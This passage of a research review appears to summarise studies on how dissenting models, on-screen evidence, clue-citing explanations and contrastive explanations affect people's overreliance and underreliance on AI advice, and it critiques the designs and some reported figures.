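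Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, which Reingold and colleagues rightly take as a sign that dissent did not merely produce underreliance. But with only two possible answers, unchanged accuracy means that underreliance did rise. The model was right on 12 reviews and wrong on eight, so for every three-percentage-point drop in how often people followed its wrong answers, they must have followed its right answers about two points less often. People shown dissent became more sceptical without clearly becoming better judges, and they reported the lowest trust in the AI of any group.

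Dissent may be most useful for showing people which answers to doubt, but the design ruled this out because the second model disagreed about every review in the study. In the test data, the two models disagreed about only 32 reviews, roughly a tenth of the total. The first model was wrong on at least eight of those, an error rate of at least 25%, compared with 13% overall. If people saw a dissenting explanation only when the models disagreed, they would know which cases deserved a closer look and would have nothing extra to read for the rest.

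### Putting the evidence on the screen

Another way to make checking easier is to show people the material the AI used. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess eight claims, such as one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. A language model judged each claim true or false from two documents, which participants could open on the same screen. Participants then chose either to use the model's verdict or to do more research. One group saw only the verdict and the model's certainty. A second also saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw reasons for the model's certainty or doubt.

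| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

Explanations made no significant difference to how often people used right or wrong verdicts. The gap between the two was 37 to 39 points in every group, so the groups were about equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. But people who read explanations opened fewer documents, apparently treating the explanation as a summary. This saved them some effort, but it would be risky if the summary misrepresented its sources.

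All but three participants opened some of the evidence. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, people followed links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time. These participants may have checked more because they didn't have to leave the page, but they also had up to five minutes per claim and instructions to judge the AI.

Every group could open the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much the evidence reduced overreliance. It also didn't measure the recovery rate, because someone who rejected a wrong verdict only had to ask for more research, which had no downside in the experiment. In a newsroom, sending 27% of correct verdicts back for more work would be expensive.

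An early trial of the task showed that evidence can also make a prediction unnecessary. When people had unlimited time and were asked whether a claim was true, they often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added the time limit to get people to pay attention to the AI. When documents are short, checking the AI's verdict takes nearly the same work as judging the claim without it.

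People also wanted to know where the evidence came from, but the researchers had deliberately left that out. Without it, some people trusted documents because they contained statistics.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints this experiment, which produced the correlation of 0.425 between trusting a system and following it. In the same results, the correlation was negative within all three groups, which is hard to reconcile with a positive one overall, so the 0.425 figure needs checking.

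Evidence can also be part of the explanation. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams alongside AI systems. The players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions and explanations from two AIs, and gave a final answer. When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. Experts can check such a claim in seconds, because the clue is in front of them and they know the subject.

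The teams did better than either the players or the AIs alone. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from a correct suggestion and were misled by a wrong one in 1.7%, so underreliance was more common than overreliance. It was worst when one of the AIs agreed with a team's wrong answer. Teams then failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues found that players trusted explanations that contained quotations or superficially resembled the question, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right. The explanations came from 16 systems, so the ones that cited clues may have been better in other ways too.

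### Explaining why the person's likely answer is wrong

Readers may already know much of what an explanation contains. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tried leaving that part out in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. One model recommended an exercise for a particular person, and another predicted what people would usually choose instead. The explanation covered only the differences between the two choices. If most people would suggest running and the system suggests swimming, the explanation gives the reasons for preferring swimming and skips whatever the two have in common. This should take less time to read and address the reader's mistake directly.

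Among the experiment's 628 participants, those who read these contrasts became significantly better at making such decisions on their own than those who read ordinary explanations, and they were no less accurate while using the AI. Contrasts with a randomly chosen alternative seemed to teach people less, but the difference was only marginally significant.

Another group had to answer first and then read a contrast with their own answer. They learned about as much and were about as accurate as people who read a contrast with a predicted answer, but they felt less competent and less in control. Predicting a person's answer may therefore bring the benefits of asking for it without these drawbacks, at least where people tend to make the same mistake. Where their mistakes differ, the contrast would address an objection the reader never had.

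These results are about skill and average accuracy, so they don't show whether people followed fewer wrong recommendations or more right ones. A contrast also gives the reader reasons against what she was about to do. If she was right and the recommendation is wrong, those reasons could lead her to give up a correct idea, so the design could increase overreliance.

The gain in skill could still matter for later overrides. Someone who knows more about exercise needs less effort to check a recommendation and is more likely to find the right answer after rejecting one. Buçinca and colleagues measured only short-term learning, so it is unclear whether people keep these skills after months of working with an AI that usually gives them the answer.
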